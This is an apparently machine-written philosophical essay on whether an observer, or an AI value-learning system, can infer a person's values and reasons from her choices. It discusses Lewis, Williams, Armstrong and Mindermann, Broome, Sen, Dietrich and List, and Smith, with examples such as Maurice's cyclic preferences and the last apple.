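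This doesn't extend directly to beliefs and desires. Sally may have good evidence that her garden wall will stand tomorrow and still be wrong, and someone may want world peace without being able to bring it about, even though neither mind has malfunctioned. So Williams also appeals to normative facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies and which actions beliefs and desires justify. The correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational overall.

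Williams argues that coherence is not enough, even for someone whose perceptions the interpreter already understands. Everything Sally perceives or does takes place within a limited region around her, which he calls a bubble. An interpreter could start with the natural interpretation and change the beliefs it assigns her about everything outside the bubble. When she seems to be thinking about the distance between two far-off hills, she would really be thinking about some contrived relation that matches distance only near her. If the interpreter changes all her attitudes in a coordinated way, they remain coherent and still fit her perceptions and actions. But Sally would then be drawing bizarre conclusions about distant things from ordinary experience of near ones. Williams excludes this interpretation because it makes her respond less well to her evidence.

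Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, replies that Williams could solve the puzzle without any norms of this kind. If perception can represent two things as a metre apart, and thought can take over that notion of a metre, then Sally can think about hills by adding up metres. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, doubts that perception can provide the notion so easily. The contrived relation and the real one match everywhere in the bubble, and the bubble can be extended to include wherever her ancestors lived. A visual state whose function is to respond to one relation therefore seems to have the function of responding to the other too. Williams concedes that a richer theory of perception might separate them. The argument for substantive reasonableness therefore rests partly on the assumption that no such theory will succeed.

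The bubble puzzle also concerns reasons for belief much more than reasons for desire. Pautz notices that Williams says less about reasons for desire, especially about what makes some final desires (desires for things for their own sake) reasonable and others not. The puzzle could establish that an interpreter must treat Sally as a sensible learner without establishing that the interpreter must treat her as wanting sensible things.

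Chalmers's second objection bears directly on values. We can easily imagine a completely amoral person, and understand one when we meet him. Someone who refuses to learn from experience is only slightly harder to imagine, but someone who rejects the simplest deductions or regularly acts against her own ends is much harder. Chalmers concludes that deduction and the fit between means and ends matter far more to interpretation than morality does, and doubts that morality matters to it at all.

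As Pautz explains, Williams's theory only requires the interpreter to minimise irrationality. Amoral people would refute the theory if it claimed that everyone responds to every reason, but it doesn't claim that. For example, a swindler lies to pensioners, counts their money and spends it on holidays. To interpret him as secretly trying to help them, the interpreter would have to attribute so many absurd beliefs to him about what helps pensioners that he would come out less reasonable overall.

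The example also shows that amoral people usually want recognisable things. The swindler wants money, comfort and perhaps admiration, and he differs from others in what he is willing to do for them. Someone who cheated pensioners to fill saucers with mud, and had no further purpose for the mud, would puzzle us in a way that the swindler doesn't. So the fact that we easily understand amoral people is good evidence that interpretation doesn't require moral reasonableness, but weaker evidence that it requires no standard at all for what is worth wanting. An opponent of Williams can say that we understand the swindler because we know from experience that people like money.

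McGinn (1986) gives a different argument against charity in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that people are mostly right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, could not arise. He finds this absurd, since they plainly do. His target is charity about belief, but an analogous argument about desire would be that people can seriously wonder whether most of what they want is worthless, and a theory of interpretation shouldn't settle that question in advance. This argument has less force against Lewis's version of charity, which compares Karl's desires with the interpreter's opinion about what is worth wanting, because the interpreter could be wrong too.

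### Is this Hume's gap?

Armstrong and Mindermann liken their theorem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", treating a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought".

The second identification is doubtful. The woman who smokes on 73% of evenings may value not smoking, but that would be a fact about her psychology. It wouldn't follow that she ought to stop or that anyone ought to take away her cigarettes.

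The theorem also has the form of an ordinary scientific difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy π given a reward function R as a sum over all possible planners p:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

Calculating this requires P(p), the prior probability of each planner. A nurse whose thermometer may be faulty has the same problem. A reading of 39 degrees fits any temperature, given a suitable fault, so she needs some idea of how likely each fault is. No one would conclude from this that the patient's temperature is a matter of what *ought* to be. Elliott explains that Lewis compared attributing contents to mental states with assigning numbers to temperatures. Which of two rooms is warmer doesn't depend on the scale we choose.

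The nurse can try a second thermometer, but other evidence about the smoker still has to be interpreted using assumptions. This evidence might include what she says about smoking, whether she regrets it the next morning and what happens in her brain. A complete policy includes everything she would say, so the theorem already covers her expressions of regret. *Normative assumptions*, a forum post by Armstrong, therefore treats "stated regret is accurate" as an extra assumption. People sometimes lie about their values or don't know them, and a database of lies labelled by other people only adds more human statements that might be mistaken. A brain scan provides evidence beyond behaviour, but Lewis's interpreter had every physical fact about Karl's brain and still needed principles to work out his desires.

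But the nurse also needs principles that are not norms, such as that mercury expands when it gets warmer. Evidence about temperatures therefore needs interpretation, just as evidence about someone's values does. To defend the comparison with Hume, one would have to show that the missing assumptions are themselves evaluative.

Some of the interpreter's assumptions appear to be normative judgements rather than psychological claims. In experiments on anchoring bias, people's offers depended on their social security numbers. Armstrong imagines two variations. In one, the seller insults or compliments the buyers, and those who receive compliments offer more. In the other, the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He would call the response to a random number a bias and the response to public insults perfectly rational, with private insults somewhere in between. The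 behaviour has the same form each time, but our view of whether the influence *should* matter to the buyer changes. A reader of the post argued that someone who enjoyed being anchored might reasonably pay for it, as people pay for other pleasures, so we need psychology to tell us what sort of things people care about before we can call anchoring a bias. If that is right, even this judgement may rest on psychology.

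Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, list several kinds of normative assumption. One is an ordinary psychological generalisation, that a red-faced person who shouts insults at you is probably angry. Others seem to be claims about what deserves weight, such as that moral values are more important than matters of taste, or that we should idealise someone's preferences by removing her unconscious prejudices. Because all of them are called "normative assumptions", it is easy to conclude from the evaluative examples that every assumption an interpreter needs is evaluative.

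They also built a simulation in which it matters a great deal which features of a person count as preferences. A program recommends videos to users. Five features of each video, such as its genre and storyline, appeal to a user's preferences, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, work on her irrationalities. The probability that she watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ_p how far it is from her irrationalities. A program that knew both and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4 where other activities scored 0. A program that chose the videos users would most prefer succeeded only about 46% of the time and gave them an average of +3.

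The two distances enter the formula in the same way. If someone relabelled the love of cliff-hangers as a preference and the love of good stories as an irrationality, the viewing data would not change, but the program that helped users would now direct them to cliff-hangers. Gorman and Armstrong supplied the labels themselves, which is acceptable in a simulation. For real viewers, whether a cliff-hanger pleases or merely hooks them looks like a psychological question, but whether being hooked could still be part of a good evening is less clearly one.

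Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume therefore depends on what "reward function" means. If it means what moves the smoker, then her choices underdetermine it, and this is hard to resolve. If it means what a helper ought to promote on her behalf, it does belong on the "ought" side, but then Hume's point applies without the theorem, even if the helper knows exactly how she plans.

### Finding values or defining them

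Armstrong also replies that there may be no fact of the matter for the evidence to underdetermine. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who really won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We may never find out about the teapot, but we think there is an answer. We already know everything relevant about the match, and whether Argentina won "properly" depends on whether we go by the referee's decision or by the rules. Armstrong thinks human values are usually more like the match. A procedure for learning them partly defines them, so we should ask whether it is a good definition for our purposes rather than whether it converges on a true reward function that nobody has defined. He recommends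 this even to moral realists, who think there is a true answer.

This is persuasive for some cases. Once we know that the smoker craves cigarettes, enjoys the first one, regrets the third and would refuse a pill that removed the craving, whether she "values smoking" may be a matter of definition. It is less persuasive for Sally and the rock. The perverse account of Sally seems false, and adopting a procedure that produced it wouldn't make it true. Where the question is one of definition, the choice of definition is also practical, since a tobacco company forecasting sales and a doctor who wants to help could reasonably choose different ones.

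If the assumptions partly define values, it matters where they come from. Armstrong proposes taking them from people. We constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and we agree far more often than we would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions we didn't learn from observation alone. A critic objected that the rules by which people infer one another's values are no easier to identify than the values themselves. Armstrong accepted this, but hoped to find both by looking inside the head, at the models people use to judge one situation better than another. He acknowledged that treating the contents of those models as a person's actual preferences requires a further normative assumption.

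He has also suggested that large language models have absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing. In an early test, he told GPT-3 that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had made a weak queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did when he was playing the computer Deep Blue for $700,000, but that he probably cared more about his young daughter's enjoyment when he was playing her. Since the move was the same, the model must have used something besides the move. A reader who tried the same prompts got sensible answers from a version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful ones from the original version. The answers may therefore have been useful partly because of the particular people who gave the feedback.

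Shared judgements are also less uniform than the chess example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. An observer who based her assumptions about rationality on those participants' judgements would have made different assumptions before and after they heard the argument.

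### Does a norm bring its source with it?

An interpreter can use a norm without endorsing it. Someone who knows what good chess looks like can work out that a player is trying to trap a queen without thinking that anyone has a reason to play chess. Lewis's remark that the distinction between rational and irrational is descriptive suggests the same attitude to norms of belief and action. Even an interpreter who endorses the norm needn't know what makes it true, since a Humean, a voluntarist and an externalist can all agree that Sally has a reason to avoid the rock. Williams likewise treats facts about justification as basic in his theory, and Pautz notes that he doesn't try to reduce them to anything else.

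The agreement ends when the interpreter has to judge final desires. Suppose that Sally's reason to avoid pain comes entirely from her desire to avoid it. The interpreter cannot then use that reason to show that Sally has the desire, because she has the reason only if the natural interpretation is correct. On the perverse interpretation, Sally wants to be hit, so by the Humean account she has a reason to be hit, and her desire is reasonable. A voluntarist who derives all reasons from what Sally wills has a similar difficulty, since the interpreter must also work out what she wills. To exclude a final desire as unreasonable, the interpreter needs a standard that doesn't depend on the attitudes being assigned.

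Pautz suggests, on Williams's behalf, that it may be a basic fact that painful and pleasant experiences give Sally reasons to want some things and avoid others. An externalist can accept this as it stands. A Humean can use these experiences only as evidence of what creatures like Sally tend to want, so he has to rely on psychology. He can still reject the perverse account of Sally, because it attributes to her a magical belief about rocks. But if someone had only sensible beliefs and a single final desire, for a saucer of mud, the Humean could call her unusual but could not, on his own theory, call her desire unreasonable.

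## Is it enough to assume that preferences are consistent?

An observer who doesn't want to judge whether a saucer of mud is worth wanting can make the weaker assumption that people's preferences are consistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, he should prefer tea to water. Philosophers and economists call this condition transitivity, and anyone who infers a reward function relies on it, because numbers can't rank things in a circle. The assumption seems neutral about reasons, since it doesn't rule out any particular preference.

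The philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that the neutrality is an illusion. By a Humean he means someone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. (This claim about rationality is separate from the view that reasons come from desires, though many people hold both.) A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also thinks that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational. On this view, if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and don't care about the actions themselves, you should prefer the first action. Your preferences should also satisfy consistency conditions such as transitivity. Broome claims that these conditions exclude nothing until someone has decided which differences between outcomes it is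 rational to care about.

### Maurice and the mountains

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out Broome's main example. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. So he ought to prefer home to mountaineering, but if those are his two options he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) His preferences form a cycle:

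home > Rome > mountaineering > home

A common argument against cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome. He will pay a little to stay at home instead, then a little to go mountaineering, then a little to go to Rome, so he ends up with the ticket he started with and less money. But his explanation of each preference makes sense, and it is hard to say where he has gone wrong.

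The usual way to defend both Maurice and transitivity is to split "home" into two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful. Staying at home after turning down the mountains also makes him a coward. His ranking then runs in a straight line:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

But this can make anyone's preferences consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for any reason or none. If we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, the cycle disappears. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give a method that works for any pattern of choices. Each option is labelled with the menu it appears on, so an apple from Monday's basket and the same apple from Tuesday's count as different options.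 No option then appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict.

Filipović illustrates where this leads with an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Treating "Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative" as a separate option makes Herb's preferences consistent, just as splitting "home" did for Maurice. If Herb counts as consistent, so does everyone else, and transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

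Broome concludes that something has to limit the splitting, and describes two ways to do it. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. On either approach, someone has to judge that cowardice is worth caring about and that the name of the rejected share is not. A moderate Humean cannot make this judgement, because she would be condemning a particular preference and not just a combination of preferences. Broome thinks she must therefore give up either her moderation or her Humeanism.

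The judgement is also harder than these two examples suggest. For Broome, a difference counts if it affects how good the outcome is. Filipović, developing a point by José Luis Bermúdez, imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but knows that if he stays home he will spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. If feeling silly is enough to split "home", it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't enough to split "Fiat". If it isn't enough, Maurice can ask why he should obey a rule that ignores something he minds. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some kinds of decision, but then an observer has to know which kind she is watching.

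### Who decides what is relevant?

A moderate Humean could leave the decision to Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses a reply by James Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he cares in particular about how mountaineering compares with staying at home. Maurice is rational if he does, but not if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular.

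Dreier also offers a test of whether Maurice's preferences are consistent. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity therefore constrains him, but only through a preference he can't act on.

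Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test too. Herb thinks well of Fiat when Renault is the alternative, so he may sincerely report that he prefers Fiat, considered in that way, to Volkswagen. His investments would be as circular as before. Mamou objects that sensible people can fail the test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but she loves skiing and would always rather be in the mountains than at home. She chooses home over Rome only because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. In her case, Rome is the option that needs splitting, and we know this only because she has explained her preferences.

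Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. The theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that this description includes everything the agent cares about. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything Maurice cares about, he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, the description is incomplete, and he is rational once it is completed. Decision theory is right in both cases, and it doesn't have to determine which one is Maurice's. Mamou assigns that task to a separate theory of representation, partly because a theory that both described and judged choices could attribute any apparent mistake to the description. He admits that Broome's argument might succeed against that separate theory. Filipović thinks it would, since a theory that accepts whatever an agent finds relevant won't rule Herb out, and a stricter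 one needs judgements of the kind Broome described.

These replies may work as defences of moderate Humeanism, but they don't help an observer who has only choices to go on. Maurice and Herb make the same pattern of choices and differ in how they would explain it. Nobody can offer Maurice the choice in Dreier's test. The observer could ask him about it, but she would then be assuming that he is honest and knows his own preferences. Mamou's reply suits an adviser whose client describes the problem, but an observer has to write the description herself. Suppose the elderly father buys ordinary soup when he is alone and low-salt soup when his daughter is with him. His purchases fit two descriptions. If the observer treats the options as two kinds of tin, his choices are inconsistent. If she counts "ordinary soup in front of my daughter" as a separate option, his choices are consistent and he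 wants to avoid a lecture.

Even so, Broome's argument doesn't show that she has to judge what it is rational to care about. Broome treats consistency as a standard that people ought to meet, but she needs it only to limit the number of hypotheses about her father. Any restriction on how finely she may describe his options will do this, provided that it is roughly true of him. She might get one from psychology, since people often mind being caught and rarely mind which shares they have turned down. This leaves the same question that came up with charity, which is whether psychology can provide enough without some view of what is worth caring about. But she can't get the restriction from his choices, because any set of choices is consistent if the options are described finely enough.

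### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, reaches a related conclusion in economics, arguing that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there were two, she would take one. This pattern violates Samuelson's condition on revealed preference, because she takes nothing rather than the apple in the first case and that same apple rather than nothing in the second.

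If all the guest wants is fruit, she made a mistake at the first basket, but if she also wants to avoid being rude, she made no mistake at either. A guest who takes an apple both times satisfies Samuelson's condition, but if she cares about manners, she has acted against her own values. We need to know what the guest was trying to do before we can say whether her choices fit together.

The same pattern can also come from a change in belief. In an older example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he may take them as evidence that the kitchen can cook a steak. Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, points out that choices like these are inconsistent only if the options stay the same from one menu to the next. He adds that choice theorists have no systematic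 way to tell whether they do, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill.

Sen's argument requires an observer to assume less than Broome's remedy does. The observer has to look outside the guest's choices, but only as far as her own rule about last apples, which the observer can attribute to her while thinking it silly. On this argument, judging her consistency requires a view about her mind, but not about what she has reason to do.

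### Can a reward function represent a norm?

The guest's rule is an example of a norm, and some machine learning researchers doubt that inverse reinforcement learning can capture norms at all. In the standard method, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that this leaves out norms that depend on the past. They simulated a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was one of consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. Its state included whether it had just given care and whether the patient was signalling at that moment, but not the last signal.

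A program that obeyed the norm provided 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function from them. In each of 500 trials, the resulting behaviour was wrong on 30% to 70% of the steps.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The state includes whether the robot has just given care, so a robot could obey the norm without memory by following a signal when there is one and otherwise continuing what it was doing. A reward function that scored both actions and states could reward this behavior, but the algorithm inferred a reward that depended only on states, which may explain much of the failure. The general point still holds if the robot can make mistakes. Suppose it neglects a consenting patient for one step. It ought to resume care at the next step, but its state is then the same as if the patient had withdrawn consent and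 it had rightly stopped.

Adding the last signal to the state would fix this, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers won't know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and that knowing this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Designers also can't include the robot's whole history, because the robot would then never be in the same state twice. Including the whole history is the menu-labelling recipe applied to time. With fine enough states, a reward function can represent any norm, but nothing the robot learns in one state applies to another. A reward function therefore can't represent a norm that refers to something its states leave out.

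Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to infer the norm directly. Their method searches through rules written in a logic with terms such as "always" and "until". For each rule, it counts roughly how many steps must be deleted from the record for the rest to obey the rule. It favours short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less often than random behaviour would. The rule then determines what the robot has to remember. But Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to provide the basic terms, such as "consent given".

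### Explaining choices by reasons

Dietrich and List make this dependence explicit. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they propose that a person's preferences come from his motivating reasons together with a relation that weighs combinations of them. Their 2016 paper turns this into a method for explaining choices. The observer first lists the properties that might matter. Some belong to an option whatever else is available, such as being a big apple. Some belong to the whole context, such as there being chocolate in the basket. Others depend on both, such as being the last fruit of its kind. An explanation then has two parts:

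- M(K), the set of properties that matter to the person in context K.
- A ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context.

If P(x, K) is the set of listed properties that option x has in context K, the person sees x as the bundle

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

and chooses an option whose bundle ranks at least as high as that of every other option available.

Three of their characters illustrate this. Bonnie cares only about size and always takes the biggest fruit. Pauline cares about size too, but she politely ranks any fruit that isn't the last of its kind above any fruit that is. From a basket of two small apples and a big banana, Bonnie takes the banana and Pauline takes an apple. William chooses as Pauline does until someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell makes him forget about politeness, so M(K) no longer includes it, and he takes the banana.

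Choices can refute an explanation of this kind. Suppose an observer thinks that Pauline cares only about size. If Pauline takes a small apple and leaves a big banana, she must rank small at least as high as big. But when the basket holds one small apple and one big banana, each the last of its kind, she takes only the banana. No ranking of sizes allows both choices, so something else must matter to her. Dietrich and List prove exactly which patterns of choice a given list of properties can explain.

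However, choices don't always single out one explanation. An early version of the 2016 paper, *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), sets out to show how choices can reveal both parts of the model, but the published version stresses that different pairs of M and ranking can produce the same choices. William may have a lapse and forget about politeness when he smells chocolate. Or he may care about politeness throughout, notice the chocolate, and have an odd but stable set of priorities that ranks size above politeness whenever there is chocolate. The difference matters for prediction. If someone wrapped the pear so that he couldn't smell it, only the first account would lead us to expect better manners.

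Dietrich and List suggest choosing between such accounts by preferring explanations that are simpler and that attribute no more to a person than his behaviour requires. These aims can conflict, since an explanation with few properties in each context may need different properties in different contexts. Dietrich and List would also use evidence other than choices, such as what people report and how their brains respond. They suggest that people may know which properties they are considering better than they know what made them consider those properties, so William's account of why he forgot his manners may be less reliable than his report that he was thinking about size.

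The list of properties also needs limits. If it includes properties as specific as "being this apple in this basket", the model can explain any choices, and Broome's problem returns. Dietrich and List regard the list as an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind that all sciences need. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Similarly, an observer uses choices to test a list and an explanation together. The observer should leave out properties that are unlikely to affect anyone, such as whether the label on a yoghurt has an even number of letters. This is a judgement about psychological plausibility, whereas Broome's remedy would depend on whether it is rational to care about the letters.

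Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, raises a problem that remains even with a sensible list. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. The hypothesis that you care only about cup colour predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would settle this case, but an observer can't always separate a property from the others that accompany it. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the properties that matter as those that *are* the person's reasons for the preference. The model would then organise facts about reasons without explaining what makes something a reason.

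He also points out that the model leaves out many of the reasons people give. You may carry an umbrella because it is raining, but what you care about is staying dry. As with Ronnie's love of dancing and the party, knowing what matters to you is not enough to identify your reason.

When the method succeeds, it identifies motivating reasons or the concerns behind them. It can also help distinguish these from mere influences, such as Othello's jealousy or, if William has a lapse, the smell of chocolate. Dietrich and List call their theory "primarily positive", meaning that it mainly describes how people choose, though they think it can also help us consider how choices ought to respond to normative reasons. Pauline leaves the last apple because she thinks taking it would be rude, and an observer could establish this by watching her choose from enough baskets and asking a few questions. But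 if the host hopes someone will finish the fruit before it goes off, she may have had a better reason to eat it.

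## If reasons come from desires, which desires should be inferred?

Pauline's host wants someone to finish the fruit. On the Humean view, Pauline has a reason to eat the last apple only if eating it would serve something she wants, such as pleasing her host. This view seems to suit anyone who infers values from choices, because the desires that explain what Pauline does are also the source of her reasons. An observer who learns why she left the apple has therefore begun to learn what she has reason to do.

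Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, splits Humeanism into two claims. The first, which he calls pure instrumentalism, is that anyone who has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The second is that the ultimate source of a person's reasons is her own desires, in a broad sense that includes valuing something or caring about it. The first claim leaves open where the reasons for ends come from, so Hubin thinks any plausible theory will accept it and only the second separates Humeans from their opponents.

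The main attraction of the second claim is its link to motivation. Reasons should be able to move people, and desires do move people. Hubin admits that people sometimes aren't moved by their own reasons, and that every theory can say a *rational* person would be moved by whatever it counts as a reason. But he thinks Humeans can say something more. A man who is told he has a reason to promote the general happiness can reply that he doesn't care about it. He can't give that reply when the reason comes from something he does care about. If the elderly father is indifferent to his blood pressure but longs to see his granddaughter married, his daughter can appeal to that desire.

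An observer who infers a person's desires has to find out exactly what that person wants. Hubin imagines a man who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to forcibly operate on the brother's brain until he feels it. Hubin argues that the man has no reason to accept, because he never wanted respect of that kind. An observer who had watched him write apologetic letters for years might have recorded only that he wants his brother's respect, and a helper who relied on that record might accept the surgeon's offer.

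### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams starts from the simplest Humean theory, on which someone has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires. Williams tests it on a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol.

Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink the petrol, even though his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle would explain his drinking it in the same way as if the bottle did contain gin. The man believes he has a reason, and he acts rationally given that belief. But a desire gives someone no reason to do something if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that doing it would satisfy the desire. The man's desire to drink *what is in this bottle* depends on his false belief that it contains gin. His desire for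 gin doesn't depend on that belief, but drinking petrol wouldn't satisfy it.

So even on a desire-based theory, what explains an action can differ from what there is reason to do. An observer who knows what the man believes can infer from his behaviour that he wants gin. To find out what he has reason to do, she also has to know what is in the bottle, which she can't learn by watching him.

Explanations and reasons can differ in other ways too. Williams points out that someone may have a reason he doesn't know about, if he is unaware of a fact that bears fairly directly on what he wants. His behaviour may then show no evidence of that reason. An unconscious desire may show clearly in behaviour and explain an action without giving a reason for it, because the desire and the action are connected only symbolically.

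### What correction adds

Williams allows for imagination as well as the correction of false beliefs. A person may lose a desire by picturing concretely what satisfying it would be like, or acquire a new desire in the same way. He may also work out how to fit two aims into one week, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Williams therefore thinks we shouldn't treat a person's motivations as fixed before he deliberates.

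Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives a more exact list of requirements. A person's beliefs about how to achieve his ends should be free of ignorance and error, and he should want each means in proportion to how much he wants the end and how likely the means is to work. His final desires should be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. Smith treats Williams's point about imagination as a further kind of coherence, in which someone who is pleased when he vividly imagines a thing should also be disposed to bring it about.

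These corrected desires are counterfactual, since they are the desires a person *would* have under better conditions. In the case of the petrol, an observer can create those conditions by telling the man what is in the bottle, and then see whether he puts it down. But nobody can give him all the relevant information about his career or his marriage, and his resulting desires might depend on the order in which he received it.

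A complete policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann use the term, would cover what a person would do after hearing any piece of information, and also after a sales pitch, a bereavement or a session with a hypnotist. An observer who knew the whole policy would still need an account of good deliberation to decide which of these experiences correct the person's desires and which merely change them.

She also has to ask what the corrected person would want the actual person to do. Smith describes someone who wants only as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would be better for him in the long run than a chocolate, so his ideal counterpart, who has perfect self-control, eats the apple. The real man can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself hard. If the pinch would hurt enough, his counterpart would want him to have the chocolate. Smith concludes that we should treat the ideal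 self as an adviser and not as an example to copy. Even a perfect record of how someone's ideal self behaves could therefore mislead a person who wanted to help him.

### When correction runs out

Even after correcting their mistakes and deliberating, some people will not want what they need. Williams considers a man who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. If the man has made no mistake, and no deliberation from his existing motivations would lead him to take the medicine, then in the internal sense he has no reason to take it. Williams adds that we can rarely know that both conditions hold. When we insist that the man has a reason, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

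That assumption is often sensible, but it is hard to refute. The daughter could attribute a hidden wish for health to her father every time he takes the ordinary soup, and nothing he bought would prove her wrong. A Humean has to allow that some people don't have this wish, or he will end up attributing to everyone whatever desires the observer thinks they should have.

One could say instead that the man has a reason to take his medicine whatever he wants. Williams argues against such external reasons by asking how a person could come to be moved by one. If Owen Wingrave came to believe that his family's military tradition gave him a reason to enlist, he would presumably acquire a motivation he now lacks. An externalist has to say that Owen would reach this belief by deliberating correctly. If he could reach it from his existing motivations, the reason was already internal. If he couldn't,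 Williams thinks he has nothing to deliberate from. An externalist can reject this last step and hold that a person may come to see that something matters without reasoning from anything he already wanted.

### Would everyone's corrected desires agree?

If correction led everyone to the same desires, an observer could learn from one person what everyone has reason to do. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the final desires that survive all reasoned criticism would be the same for every *possible* agent. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and possible people who wanted something else would have different reasons.

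Smith expected moral argument to make people's desires converge. As people examined their beliefs about what is desirable, made them more coherent and dropped the ones they couldn't defend, their desires would change to match. He now thinks this defence of convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises carefully and find satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants to maximise the good, while Shcanlon ends up with principles of the kind people could agree to live by. To say that one of them reasoned badly, we would have to know whose premises deserved belief, which requires already knowing what is desirable. Smith can't assume that knowledge, because he had hoped to establish what is desirable by showing that ideal reasoners converge.

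Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites, and he thinks we can likewise rank agents by how well they do what agents do. Ideal agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

Smith then considers an ideal agent as a Humean would describe him, with coherent desires, complete knowledge of the means to his ends, and self-control. This agent could still fail, because what he wants now may lead him to ruin something he will want later, and other people may get in his way. He would be more secure if he and everyone else had two further desires. One is that all agents have the capacities to acquire knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use would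 interfere with others. Smith proposes that anyone who lacks these desires is open to criticism as an agent.

Ideal agents therefore converge on much less. They all want to help and not to interfere, so everyone has reasons to do both, whatever they happen to want. Ideal agents may otherwise want quite different things. Smith used to find this worrying, but now thinks it leaves people free to decide how to live.

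If he is right, an observer can't find out whether a bully has a reason to leave others alone by studying the bully's choices, because the bully has that reason even if he has never shown any sign of a desire to leave them alone. But she does have to learn about him in particular to find out whether he has a reason to take up mountaineering.

The argument depends on the idea that a theory of reasons is better if its ideal agents succeed more securely. A Humean could object that a powerful recluse who needs nobody's help seems to be a perfectly good agent. Smith can answer that the recluse succeeds only because he happens to be powerful or isolated. But the recluse's agency is not obviously defective just because other people could have stopped him. Smith also admits that he has not yet shown his account of ideal agents to be the best one, and that the argument leaves the content and weight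 of the two reasons very vague.

### Inferring one value from another

An observer who can't count on convergence has to learn about each person separately, and people care about far more than their choices ever reveal. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. Statistics about other people can help predict someone's taste in music, but they are less useful for highly personal circumstances and useless for catastrophes that have never happened.

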